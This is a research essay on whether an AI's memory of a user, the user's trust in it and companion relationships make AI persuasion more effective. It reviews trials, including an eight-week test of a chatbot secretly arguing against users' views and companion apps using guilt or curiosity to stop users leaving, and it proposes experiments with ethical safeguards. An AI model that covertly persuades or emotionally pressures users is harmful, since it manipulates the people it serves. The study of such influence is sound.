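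In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people's sadness that their conversations were over grew by an average of 1.92 points per week, but their feeling of being connected to the AI and understood by it fell by 1.70 points per week. The relationship-seeking versions were about 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding versions in the first conversation, and this gap shrank to 4 points by the twentieth.

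The decline in feeling connected seems to contradict Akbulut and colleagues, who found that closeness rose with every session. Kirk and colleagues first asked these questions at the end of the first week, after five conversations, which is when Akbulut and colleagues stopped, so closeness could grow for a week and then fall. However, the trials also used different questions and conversation topics, so timing is only one possible explanation.

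The evidence that time caused these changes is also weaker than the evidence that memory had little effect on them, because neither trial randomly assigned people to have more or fewer conversations. In Akbulut and colleagues' trial, the topics also changed from day to day. People described an ideal relationship in the first session and planned a difficult conversation in the fifth, and an AI may be more useful for the second task.

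Kirk and colleagues also had a separate group of 1,506 people talk with the AI in a single session. Compared with this group, people in the four-week trial had about twice the odds of choosing to say goodbye to the AI at the end, which took them extra time. Both groups came from the same pool of volunteers, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people between them.

### What the trials leave open about persuasion

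Neither trial reports how far the AI moved people toward a position the researchers had assigned it. Akbulut and colleagues' AI was meant to help people think through their own relationships, not to argue for a position, so people could become more willing to take its advice without being persuaded of anything they had resisted.

Kirk and colleagues collected data that could show whether memory makes AI more persuasive. In the policy debates, their AI argued for one side, and participants rated their support for the proposal from 0 to 100 before and after each conversation. About 1,000 people had up to 20 debates each, half of them with memory. The article does not report how much participants' support changed. If the researchers compared the two halves, they could probably detect a gain of one or two points from memory, but not one as small as 0.43 points.

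That comparison would be especially interesting because the memories came from earlier debates with the same person, so they could include which arguments had worked or failed. In theory, that kind of record would be the most useful. But the instructions for writing the summaries specified facts, preferences, emotions and advice, so the summaries may often have left out reactions to particular arguments.

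The trials were also short compared with ordinary use. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial talked with the AI for a total of about 1 hour 40 minutes to 3 hours 20 minutes, and those in Akbulut and colleagues' trial for at most 1 hour 40 minutes. By contrast, the ChatGPT users whose saved memories Dash and colleagues analyzed had each been active for at least 90 days.

Akbulut and colleagues designed their trial to detect differences of 0.30 standard deviations, about ten times the personalization gain in the UK political experiments. The trial would therefore probably have missed an effect of memory on closeness or advice-taking, even one several times larger than that gain.

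### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

A longer trial measured persuasion directly but did not vary memory. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. People who already used another AI could import a document describing their preferences and their history with that AI, so the chatbot could know a good deal about them from the start. Everyone used the service for four weeks before the experiment began, and their average trust in it rose slightly over those weeks, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

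For the next eight weeks, 1,422 participants used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was told to do this briefly, and only when a conversation touched on a related subject such as jobs or taxes. The others used the same chatbot without those instructions. During the final survey, 632 of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. Participants had agreed at the start that they might see persuasive information.

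| Method | Persuasive effect in standard deviations (95% interval) | Change in the share taking the chatbot's side |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) | 21 percentage points |

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion had a total effect about as large as the 0.03 standard deviations that personalization alone added in the UK political experiments. All the groups had the same personalization features, so the trial can't show whether the effect would have been smaller without them. It does show that four weeks of getting used to an assistant and then eight more weeks of use don't by themselves make its passing remarks very persuasive.

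One reason was that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations. The researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, but 40% of the people the chatbot was supposed to persuade still never saw a mention. When it did raise the subject, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

But rarity doesn't fully explain the small effect. Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people who encountered the arguments was 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. They also used people's earlier conversations to predict who would give the chatbot the most chances to persuade them. The top third by this prediction had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third but were no more persuaded. A long memory might help an assistant spot good moments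 to bring up a subject, but having more such moments didn't increase persuasion in this study.

Trust made no clear difference either. The effect was 0.060 standard deviations among people who trusted the service before the hidden persuasion began and 0.021 among those who did not, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38).

The effect also did not clearly build up over time. The researchers asked people each week whether they supported a basic income, and the group with hidden persuasion did not differ significantly from the others in any of the seven surveys. The effects of individual remarks may have faded before the next one came. The estimated effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had a conversation suited to the subject within a day of the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had one within a week. This pattern is only suggestive, because people who talk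 about money or work shortly before a survey may differ from the rest in other ways. If effects do fade this quickly, a year of occasional remarks from an assistant could leave someone's opinion little changed, however much the assistant had learned about them.

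## Companion systems and separating trust from tailoring

Participants in the trial by Velez and colleagues used their assistant for about three months. Users of companion systems, which are chatbots for friendship, romance or emotional support, may feel much closer to their chatbot than those participants did to their assistant. They might accept an argument from it that they would reject from an unfamiliar chatbot, even if the wording were the same. A researcher comparing the two chatbots could then mistake the effect of trust for the effect of tailoring.

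### Why a companion might persuade more

The simplest reason is familiarity, since a year of good advice can build trust. Attachment could add to this if people go along with a companion to please it, but the evidence for this kind of social pressure is thin. *Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots* notes that researchers have rarely tested directly whether liking someone makes people comply with their requests. It also cites work by Burger and colleagues in which the urge to return a favour weakened significantly after a week.

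People may also believe that a companion means well. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes research by Tormala and Lu in which people were more receptive to messages opposing their opinion when told that the messages came from an AI, because they considered AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading than a person. A year of friendly conversation might strengthen that impression, but trying to persuade people can damage it. In the trial by Velez and colleagues, the assistant with hidden instructions brought up basic income in only two or three conversations per person. Its users still rated it 0.13 standard deviations more likely to be trying to persuade them and were 0.11 standard deviations less willing to keep using it.

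A companion that talks with someone every day also has more chances to influence them, though suitable subjects may not come up often. In that trial, everyday money and work topics made up 4.5% of conversations, and immigration only 0.3%. More chances can increase a companion's total influence without making any single argument more persuasive, so a fair comparison between a companion and a stranger has to give both the same number of attempts.

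### Dividing up the difference

The relationship effect is the extra persuasion that comes from someone's trust in or attachment to a system, whatever the message says. Researchers can measure it by comparing the same generic message from a companion and from a stranger. If personalizing the message adds more persuasion with a companion than with a stranger, the difference is the interaction between the relationship and the tailoring.

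Suppose that arguments for the city's driving charge have these effects. The figures are invented.

| Persuader | Generic message | Tailored message | Personalization gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 8.0 pp | 8.5 pp | 0.5 pp |
| Companion | 11.0 pp | 12.5 pp | 1.5 pp |

The tailored companion beats the untailored stranger by 4.5 pp, which divides up as follows:

4.5 = 3.0 (relationship) + 0.5 (tailoring) + 1.0 (interaction)

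Tailoring alone accounts for only a ninth of the 4.5-point persuasive advantage that a companion with a detailed memory has over an ordinary chatbot. A headline could truthfully report the full difference, but many readers would credit the memory for it. The interaction between trust and tailoring can't be credited to either one, because it appears only when both are present.

The interaction could be positive if people welcome personal remarks from a friend but find them intrusive from a stranger. It could be negative if people who trust a companion accept even its generic arguments, which leaves less for tailoring to add. If the companion tailors its message using a year of conversations and the stranger has only someone's age and party, part of the extra 1.0 pp may come from better data rather than trust. To rule this out, both persuaders need the same record of the person.

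### What studies of companions have measured

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika, a popular companion app, or to play word games. They asked both groups to do this for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days, and 155 people finished. Replika had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. It did seem to increase people's desire for company and support, which averaged 1.95 on a five-point scale after a week, compared with 1.46 in the word-game group. The difference was similar after two weeks but had disappeared by the last day.

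The trial shows that three weeks with a companion don't transform most people's social lives, but with fewer than 80 people in each group at the end, it would usually have missed effects smaller than about 0.45 standard deviations. It also didn't measure persuasion, and someone can trust a companion's advice without becoming more or less lonely.

*How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 303 people who already had AI companions, then asked 110 of them to talk with a generic chatbot called Study Bot once a week for four weeks. About three-quarters stayed to the end. Participants' opinions of their own companion strongly predicted their opinions of Study Bot, and the two sets of opinions began to converge from the third week.

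This result suggests that some of people's trust in a companion may transfer quickly to a new system. If that trust makes a system more persuasive, a persuader might not need months to build a relationship with someone who is used to companions. But people may also just rate most chatbots alike once the novelty wears off. Hwang and colleagues had no comparison group of people without companions and didn't measure persuasion.

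Attachment can grow during ordinary use, at least for some people. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), reported attachment rose by 61% in the group that actively used AI and did not change significantly in the comparison group. Eighteen people became more attached and also said they had developed an emotional attachment. Six of them described the AI as a friend they could trust for advice. A relationship effect would probably be largest in these people, and an average over all users could hide it.

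### Trusting an AI and being persuaded by it

People don't always change their minds most for the AI they trust most. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 UK adults talk with GPT-5 for three to five minutes about one of five topics, such as space exploration or higher taxes for the rich. They randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the proposal and to behave like an extravert or an introvert.

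People trusted the model more when it shared their opinion, and found it warmer and more competent. They also rated it more persuasive, but changed their minds less. Matching the model's personality to the person's didn't help. The extraverted and introverted versions both moved opinions by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, whatever the person's personality. Introverts even trusted the introverted model less than extraverts did.

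A model that agrees with someone mostly offers reasons they already accept, so it has little room to change their opinion. These results therefore don't show that trust makes people harder to persuade. Chance may also explain part of the pattern. Someone whose usual opinion of a proposal is 60 out of 100 might answer 70 before the conversation and 60 afterwards without being persuaded of anything. This drop would look like successful persuasion if the model had argued against the proposal, and like failed persuasion if it had argued in favour. Eder and colleagues had no comparison group that skipped the conversation, so they couldn't subtract such changes.

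Their experiment raises a problem for would-be persuaders. An AI can earn trust by agreeing with people, but to change their minds it has to disagree at some point, and nobody knows how much of the trust would survive that disagreement.

### Arguing less with an AI

Arguing against a message makes people think of more reasons for their own opinion, which makes them harder to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung on whether people argue less with an AI. Participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants they were talking with a chatbot and others they were talking with a person, but an AI wrote all the replies and tried to change everyone's mind.

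People who thought they were talking with an AI changed their minds more. They also openly disagreed less, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than humans. Many said that AI couldn't really hold an opinion, or that its opinion was fixed in advance. Tomaino argues that people enjoy changing someone's mind, so they make less effort when they think they can't.

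Three further tests support this explanation. The AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told people that the AI could be persuaded, and when they gave people the goal of persuading it. Tomaino reports that the advantage disappeared when people received a single message that they couldn't reply to.

This mechanism may help an impersonal assistant more than a companion. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, both memory and a warm manner made AI seem more conscious and more like a friend. People who see a companion this way may think they can change its mind, and argue with it as they would with a friend. A companion that remembers losing an argument to them last month would encourage them to argue more. So attachment could make someone trust a companion more but also resist its arguments more.

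The effect may not apply to every subject. Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, reports on a study in which talking with an AI weakened belief in conspiracies by the same amount whether people thought it was a machine or a person. Facts may matter more in a conversation about a conspiracy theory than in one about when to exercise, so arguing back would have less effect. No experiment described here tested that explanation.

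### Companions that ask people to stay

No published experiment seems to have measured how far an established companion changes its user's opinion on an issue. The closest research on companion apps concerns the decision to end a conversation, which matters to the companies that make the apps. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined six apps. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. Five of the apps replied with guilt, pressure or a tempting hint in 13.5% to 59% of cases. The sixth, Flourish, which is designed for wellbeing, never did.

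The researchers then had 1,161 US adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. Participants could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. The table shows what they did after four of the six replies the researchers tested.

| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Wished the person a peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| Said it needed the person | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
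| Pretended to grab the person's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Hinted that it had one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 |

Everyone in each group got the same reply, so tailoring can't explain the differences between groups. A relationship can't explain much either, since participants had met the companion only 15 minutes earlier. The most effective reply apparently worked through curiosity. Guilt didn't explain any of the effects, as De Freitas and colleagues had expected, because guilt usually depends on an established relationship. The same appeal to guilt might work better on someone who has used a companion for a year.

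Staying for another minute is also a much smaller concession than giving up an opinion. In about three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, people repeated that they wanted to leave.

One test with a general assistant did measure opinions. In the third week of the trial by Velez and colleagues, all participants were paid to discuss social media with the assistant they had been using. The assistant secretly presented social media positively to some participants and gave the rest a balanced view. The positive version shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations more than the balanced one, and a difference of 0.10 remained three weeks later. This suggests that a familiar assistant can change opinions when people discuss the subject directly with it. The test didn't include an unfamiliar assistant for comparison, so we can't tell whether familiarity helped.

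### Who chooses a companion, and who keeps it

Surveys of users can't fill this gap, because people choose whether to use a companion. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a survey of 1,131 Character.AI users, found that people with smaller social networks were more likely to use it for companionship. Such people might be easier or harder to persuade than others for reasons unrelated to the app. If companion users followed AI advice more often than other people, the relationship might be the cause, or people who already trusted AI might be more likely to sign up.

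Comparing new users with long-term users doesn't solve the problem, because many people quit. Suppose 100 people start using a companion. When it makes an argument, half of them move by 12 pp and the other half by 6 pp, for an average of 9 pp. A year later, 60% of the first group and 20% of the second still use it. The remaining users move by 10.5 pp on average, although nobody has become easier to persuade.

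Random assignment removes this bias but creates another problem. Guingrich and Graziano paid people to use a companion that most had not sought out. Someone who chats for ten minutes a day to earn a bonus may never become as attached as someone who downloaded the app because they were lonely.

### Swapping the persona and the memory

Researchers could avoid both problems by recruiting people who already have a companion. A random half would get an argument from their own companion, and the rest would get the same argument, word for word, from a new chatbot. Since both groups would consist of companion users, self-selection couldn't produce a difference between them. The result would apply only to people who choose companions, but they are the people most exposed to this kind of influence.

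To study everyone else, researchers could randomly assign people to use assistant A or B for several months, then randomly choose which of the two presents the argument to each person. Everyone would have equal experience with AI, but only half would hear the argument from the assistant they knew. Participants would have to use the unfamiliar assistant only once or twice, because Hwang and colleagues' participants began to see a new chatbot much like their own companion by the third weekly conversation.

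To measure tailoring within a relationship, researchers could instead keep the companion's name, voice and manner but remove its memory for half of its users. In the invented example, this would reveal the 1.5 pp gain. But if a companion suddenly forgets a user's divorce, the user may be too hurt to listen to it, and the resulting drop in persuasion would look like a loss of tailoring. People can react strongly to changes in a companion. When Replika removed its erotic roleplay feature, users described something like grief, according to De Freitas and colleagues.

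A less disruptive version would let the companion keep its memory for ordinary conversation. A separate model without access to that memory would write the argument, and the companion would deliver it in its usual voice. Users would notice no gaps in the companion's memory, and the argument would still be generic.

The opposite swap gives the old memory to a new persona, with a different name and manner. Comparing it with a new persona that has no memory would show the 0.5 pp gain from memory when the assistant is unfamiliar. This situation already occurs when people move their records from one company's assistant to another's. An unfamiliar assistant with too much personal information may seem intrusive, which would reduce the gain. Researchers could test this by telling a random half of the participants in advance that the new assistant had received their old record.

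Only an experiment with all four combinations can measure the interaction, and it would have to be large. With a standard deviation of 16 points, about 450 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the 3.0 pp relationship effect with generic messages. The same chance of detecting the 1.0 pp interaction would require about 8,000 people in each of the four groups.

### Why trust ratings are weaker evidence

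Researchers often use an easier method called mediation analysis. They ask people how much they trust the AI and calculate how much of its persuasive effect occurs through trust. To do this, they multiply the amount the companion raises trust by the extra persuasion associated with each additional point of trust.

Suppose a companion raises trust by 20 points, and people who report 10 points more trust are persuaded by 1.5 pp more. The calculation gives a trust effect of 3.0 pp, which happens to match the relationship effect in the example. But researchers randomly assigned only the companion, not the trust. Some people may be agreeable by nature, so they report more trust and are also easier for anyone to persuade. In that case, raising their trust might not make them easier to persuade, yet the calculation would still give 3.0 pp. Being persuaded can also increase trust, because people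 who have just been persuaded may decide that the persuader was trustworthy.

In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, Replika users who wanted more social contact reported larger effects of the chatbot on their relationships. A mediation analysis attributed 57% of this link to anthropomorphism, the tendency to see the chatbot as humanlike. The coefficient linking anthropomorphism to reported effects was 0.30 among Replika users and 0.31 among people playing word games. Word games are unlikely to affect relationships by seeming human, so the coefficient may partly reflect how people answer questionnaires, since some choose more extreme answers to every question.

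People's ratings of a chatbot can also fail to show why it persuaded them. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot shifted people's moral judgments for at least two weeks, although they didn't rate it as more likeable or convincing than one that wasn't trying to change them. In the flood-protection experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who trusted the assistant more were more persuaded, but trust didn't explain the effect of either warmth or tailoring.

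Researchers would learn more by changing users' trust directly. For example, they could have an assistant make an obvious mistake about an unrelated subject for a random half of its users, then give everyone the same argument. If the mistake made the argument less persuasive, trust would be a plausible cause, though the mistake might also have made people read more carefully.

### Trust also produces the data

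Trust and tailoring are also hard to separate because people tell more to those they trust. According to social penetration theory, which Hwang and colleagues use to explain companionship, people become close by gradually revealing more, about more subjects and in more depth. Users also tell chatbots sensitive things that they wouldn't tell another person. In the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, people revealed slightly more to an assistant that remembered them. A relationship can therefore improve tailoring by providing better information about the user.

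In the model from the theory section, ten observations of a weak trait gave a gain of 0.45 pp, and ten of a stronger trait gave 1.34 pp. If someone reveals the stronger trait only to a companion they trust, the relationship would add 0.89 pp in this model through the data alone. In an experiment that removed the companion's memory, all of this gain would look like an effect of tailoring, even though the companion would not have had the information without that trust.

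To separate trust from tailoring, researchers could collect everyone's personal information before the relationship begins and give the same record to the familiar and the unfamiliar system. They would also have to use a fixed message, because in a live conversation a person might tell a trusted companion about her debts again within minutes of its memory being removed, but not mention them to an unfamiliar system. The companion's supposedly generic argument would then be partly tailored, and some of the 3.0 pp relationship effect would be due to personalization.

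## Experiments that could settle the question

No experiment has randomly varied how much of someone's history a persuasive AI can use and reported how much opinions changed. A trial that did this could show whether a longer history makes personalization more persuasive. Running it with older and newer models would show whether this effect depends on model capability.

### The basic design

Researchers would recruit people who have used an assistant for at least a year and ask all of them to donate their chat history. In each conversation of the trial, the model would get one of four amounts of that history, chosen at random:

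- nothing beyond what the person says in that conversation, which is the untailored control
- a thin profile with the person's age, party and a few similar facts
- ten past conversations, picked at random from the year
- the whole year of conversations

All participants have to donate their full conversation history, even though the model often sees only part of it. Otherwise, comparing long histories with short ones would also compare heavy users with light users, who may differ in how easily they change their minds. Picking the ten conversations at random avoids a similar problem, since the ten latest would differ from the full history in recency as well as size.

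A year of chat history may contain too few conversations to differ much from the ten-conversation condition. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) used histories donated by people who used ChatGPT at least weekly. The typical donor had about one conversation every four days, or roughly 90 a year, and sent 1.2 messages a day. The trial should therefore also include heavier users, like the 300 paid donors in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), who gave researchers about 138,000 conversations, an average of 460 each.

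Testing two generations of model with each amount of history gives eight combinations. Each participant would have one conversation per combination, in random order and each on a different issue. The model would argue for a randomly chosen side, and participants would rate their agreement before the conversation, right after it and a month later.

The older model may be unable to read a whole year of chats at once. Researchers could give both models the same summary, which would test how well each model uses the same information. Or they could let each model search and summarize the record itself, which is closer to how products work. I expect the second version to favour the newer model more, so a trial that used only the first could miss part of the benefit of a stronger model.

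Participants should also make real choices, such as dividing a small sum between charities on opposite sides of an issue, because people's opinions of advice can be a poor guide to how they act on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people preferred advice from an AI, but the advice did not significantly change how much real money they gave to a malaria charity. But the evidence for no effect was weak, so the advice may have had a small effect.

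### What each control prevents

A long record might change a model's behaviour whatever information it contains about the person, as artificial conversations did in Jain and colleagues' sycophancy experiments. To test this, a ninth conversation could use someone else's record of the same length. If it persuaded as well as a conversation using the person's own record, any gain from the record would not be due to the personal information.

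Messages tailored to another person's record can't replace the untailored control, because wrong personal details sometimes make a message worse than a generic one. Using another person's record also creates a privacy problem, since the model might mention that person's divorce, for example. To prevent this, researchers could have a model rewrite the record until nobody could recognize its owner.

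All conditions need the same instructions about personalization. Otherwise an effect of the instructions would look like an effect of the data, as probably happened on the first day of the trial by Akbulut and colleagues. The instructions also have to be true when the model has no data, which rules out "you know a lot about this person" but allows "use anything you know about this person."

The number of factual claims matters because models that made more claims were also more persuasive in the UK political experiments. A model with a year of history might make more claims because it has more to talk about, or fewer because it uses its words for personal details. Researchers could set a target for length and number of claims, and have a second model check each reply before the participant sees it. This is practical, since GPT-4o's claim counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional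 fact-checkers in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues.

Experiments should also fix the number of turns and the total conversation time. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, conversations averaged 5.2 minutes with human advisers and 4.1 minutes with AI advisers, so the extra time could explain part of any difference in persuasion.

If the conversations are allowed to vary, adjusting for their length and claims in the analysis can introduce new bias, because both are partly results of the personal data. For example, people who keep talking for longer may have already been open to the argument.

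Keeping length and time equal also removes some effects that personalization would have in everyday use. For example, a personal conversation could persuade people partly by interesting them more, so that they stay longer. A second part of the trial could leave length and time uncontrolled to measure the total effect, while the controlled part measures whether the arguments improved.

### How many people the trial needs

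The required numbers depend on how much opinions vary for reasons unrelated to the trial. Suppose that, among people who start with the same opinion, final opinions have a standard deviation (σ) of 15 pp. For an 80% chance of detecting a gain of d with a two-sided 5% test, each of two groups needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Detecting a gain of 1 pp requires about 3,500 people per group. Halving the gain quadruples that number, so detecting a gain of 0.43 pp requires about 19,000.

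It is harder to detect growth in the gain, for example from one model generation to the next. The growth is a difference between two differences, so it contains the random error of four averages instead of two. The 2 in the formula becomes a 4, and detecting growth of 1 percentage point requires about 7,000 people in each of four groups.

These numbers apply only if researchers also ask for people's opinions before the conversation. Otherwise, the standard deviation might be 28 pp, as in earlier examples, and detecting a gain of 1 pp would take about 12,300 people per group. Some researchers worry that asking twice makes people stick to their first answer. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, found no such problem in six studies. In a larger test with 13,163 US adults, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure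 Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, found that asking twice made effects slightly smaller. They still recommend it in most cases because the added precision usually outweighs this loss. Here, asking twice would probably shrink the effects in every condition, which could make the gain look slightly smaller but wouldn't produce a false one.

Having several conversations with each person reduces the numbers much further. Each participant then serves as their own comparison, so differences in how easily people change their minds cancel out. The total number of people becomes

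N = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² × (1 − ρ) / (k × d²),

where k is the number of conversations each person has in each of the two conditions. The correlation ρ measures how similar one person's results are from one conversation to the next, after accounting for starting opinions. The table assumes ρ = 0.1. In the eight-conversation design, each person talks twice with a model that has the full year and twice with one that has nothing, so k = 2 for the gain. For growth between models, k = 1 and the 2 again becomes a 4.

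| What the trial should detect | Total people, one conversation each | Total people, eight conversations each |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of 1 pp | 7,100 | 1,600 |
| Gain of 0.43 pp | 38,200 | 8,600 |
| Growth of 1 pp between models | 28,300 | 6,400 |

This design needs fewer people but not fewer conversations, which suits this trial because donors are much scarcer than computing time. The formula assumes the gain is the same for everyone. If individual gains vary with a standard deviation of 3 pp, the 1,600 rises only to about 1,660.

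When people have repeated conversations, one conversation may affect the next. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, work out when this matters in experiments with two conditions. In one of their examples, using both of each person's answers instead of only the first cut the standard error from 0.070 to 0.033. A trial using only first answers would need about 4.5 times as many people to be that precise. But combining the answers gives the right result only if the average carryover from the first condition to the second is the same in both orders.

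The first conversation might affect the second. Someone who has just talked with an AI that knew about their debts could be warier in the next conversation. If that lowered persuasion by 0.4 pp, and a generic conversation had no such effect, the combined estimate would overstate the gain by 0.2 pp, nearly half of the gain found in the UK. Liu and Zhang advise against using a test for carryover to decide whether to combine the answers, because the test often misses it. They recommend reporting how large the carryover would have to be to change the conclusion. Carryover can't affect people's first conversations, which are an ordinary randomized experiment on their own. With 6,400 people, comparing only those conversations would measure the gain to within about 1 pp.

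The results after a month will be less conclusive. If the gain fades as fast as GPT-4o's overall effect did in the UK experiments, a 1 pp gain would shrink to about 0.4 pp, and detecting it would take roughly six times as many people.

Effects on real choices are also hard to measure precisely. If about half of people choose each of two options and each person chooses once, detecting a shift of one percentage point takes about 39,000 people per group, while detecting a shift of five points takes about 1,600. The trial could rule out large effects on yes-or-no choices, but not small ones.

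### Finding people who will donate their chats

The study that supplied the histories to Sehgal and colleagues had 2,884 eligible weekly ChatGPT users, of whom 767 (27%) completed it and donated their history. About 62% of those donors said they had used ChatGPT for more than a year, so only about one in six eligible users would be suitable for this trial.

At that rate, researchers would have to invite about 170,000 weekly ChatGPT users for the version with 28,300 people and one conversation each. Prolific, the research platform those donors came from, has about 168,000 active workers in the US, UK and Canada, and not all of them use ChatGPT weekly. The version with eight conversations would require about 39,000 invitations, which is a lot for one study, but several research groups could manage it together.

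People share more readily when they have less to lose. In *Trust by Context, Not by Design* (2026), 91.7% of 205 people in Switzerland agreed to donate the questions they had just asked a civic chatbot, a much smaller request than a year of private conversations. Among the Character.AI users in *The Rise of AI Companions*, 237 of 1,131 (21%) donated chats, even though they could remove parts before uploading them. These donors were more often single, had used the app longer and disclosed more to it than non-donors.

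This kind of selection doesn't bias the comparison between conditions, since everyone in the trial is a donor, but it does limit who the result applies to. Donors may mind less than other people when an AI uses their data, in which case the trial would overstate the gain for everyone else. When Sehgal and colleagues later asked the 767 donors for another kind of record, the 425 who agreed had used ChatGPT about as much as those who did not. That is mildly reassuring, but the comparison doesn't include people who had never donated.

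Richer data would be even harder to get. Respondents in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) were willing to give chatbots access to their chat history in exchange for more personalized answers, but not their email, search history or the data on their devices. A subscription worth $200 a month didn't change this. Researchers could therefore learn a lot from the trial about the effect of long chat records, but very little about an assistant that also reads someone's email.

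Researchers could also get chat histories through data companies. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used ChatGPT and Gemini histories that people had shared for payment through the company Measure Protocol. The researchers received them without names and had no way to contact the donors. For a persuasion trial, the company would have to invite the donors and ask for new consent, because consent to let researchers read their chats doesn't cover letting an AI use those chats to change their minds.

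Some participants will quit. In the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, 9.75% of those who finished the first session didn't finish the last, with no significant difference between groups. But even a small difference in dropout can bias the results. Suppose a conversation normally moves people by 9 pp, but 5% of people find the AI with their full history so unsettling that they leave unpersuaded, before giving a final rating. If everyone else still moves by 9 pp, the researchers would see no difference between the conditions, even though the history reduced the average effect by 0.45 pp. They should pay people to give a final rating even if they end the conversation early.

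### Persuading people with their own secrets

In the University of Zurich experiment on Reddit, researchers profiled people and tried to persuade them without their consent. A trial with a year of private chats needs much more careful consent, because the material is more intimate. Donors also may not know what it contains, because ChatGPT saves most of its notes about users without being asked. Dash and colleagues give the example of a saved note about a user's fear of failure, especially in major career decisions, which a persuader could easily exploit.

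Participants should therefore be able to see the data the model will receive, and delete any of it, before they agree to take part. They should also know that the AI will argue for a randomly assigned position. Telling everyone that the AI may or may not have their history also helps the experiment by keeping expectations the same in every condition.

Donated chats also describe friends, partners and colleagues who never agreed to take part. Software can remove names, but a participant will still recognize their own sister. The fairest rule may be to forbid the model from mentioning other people's health, relationships or finances.

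Every such protection makes the trial less like the case that worries people most. If participants delete their most painful conversations and the model is barred from exploiting their fears, the trial may measure a smaller gain than an unscrupulous persuader could achieve. I think researchers should accept this and report the result as a test of the permitted data, because measuring the effect of exploiting people's fears would require doing it to participants.

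Researchers can limit the harm by choosing issues with reasonable arguments on both sides, such as whether a city should charge drivers, and randomly assigning which side the AI argues, so that the trial doesn't push the whole group in one direction. Elections, medical decisions and personal debts are poor choices, even though personal data might matter most there.

Deciding when to explain the study to participants is difficult because researchers want to measure opinions again after a month. Correcting one-sided claims immediately would change the opinions they are trying to measure, but waiting would leave people with those claims for a month. A compromise is to correct false claims immediately in every condition and wait until the end to explain who got which version. Participants in the trial by Akbulut and colleagues could have all their data permanently removed once they knew the trial's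 purpose, and the trial proposed here should offer the same.

### What each view predicts

Researchers should publish what they will count as support for each view before they see any results. Otherwise, almost any pattern could seem to fit one of them. The table shows invented gains, in percentage points over a model with no history.

| View | Thin profile | Ten conversations | A year |
|---|---|---|---|
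| More history keeps helping, with either model | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| The gain levels off early, with either model | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Only stronger models can use history: older model | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Only stronger models can use history: newer model | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

The key comparison for the first two views is between ten conversations and a year of history. With 6,400 people, the trial would measure this difference to within about 0.35 pp. A reasonable rule is to conclude that the gain keeps rising if the whole 95% interval is above zero, and that it has levelled off if the whole interval is below 0.5 pp. An interval from 0.1 to 0.4 pp would meet both conditions, which would mean that history keeps helping, but by very little. An interval from −0.1 to 0.6 pp would support neither view.

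Levelling off could mean that people don't differ much in what persuades them, or that current models can't find the useful parts of a long record. If the newer model levelled off at the same height as the older one, the first explanation would be more likely, though that result wouldn't prove that every future model would stop there.

If personalization needs stronger models, the gain from a year of history should be larger with the newer model than with the older one. The gain could also be smaller, if the newer model learns more from the conversation itself. Researchers could check this by repeating the comparison with fixed messages. If history helped the newer model with fixed messages but not in conversation, the model was probably learning from the conversation what it would otherwise have learned from the history.

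Finally, the gain might really come from the relationship. All eight conversations in this design are with the same unfamiliar assistant, so months of attachment can't explain a difference between them. If so, the gain here should be close to zero, and people's own assistants should persuade them more than an unfamiliar one does, with or without the record. Testing the second prediction requires the persona and memory swaps described in the section on companions.

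### Why one small null result wouldn't decide it

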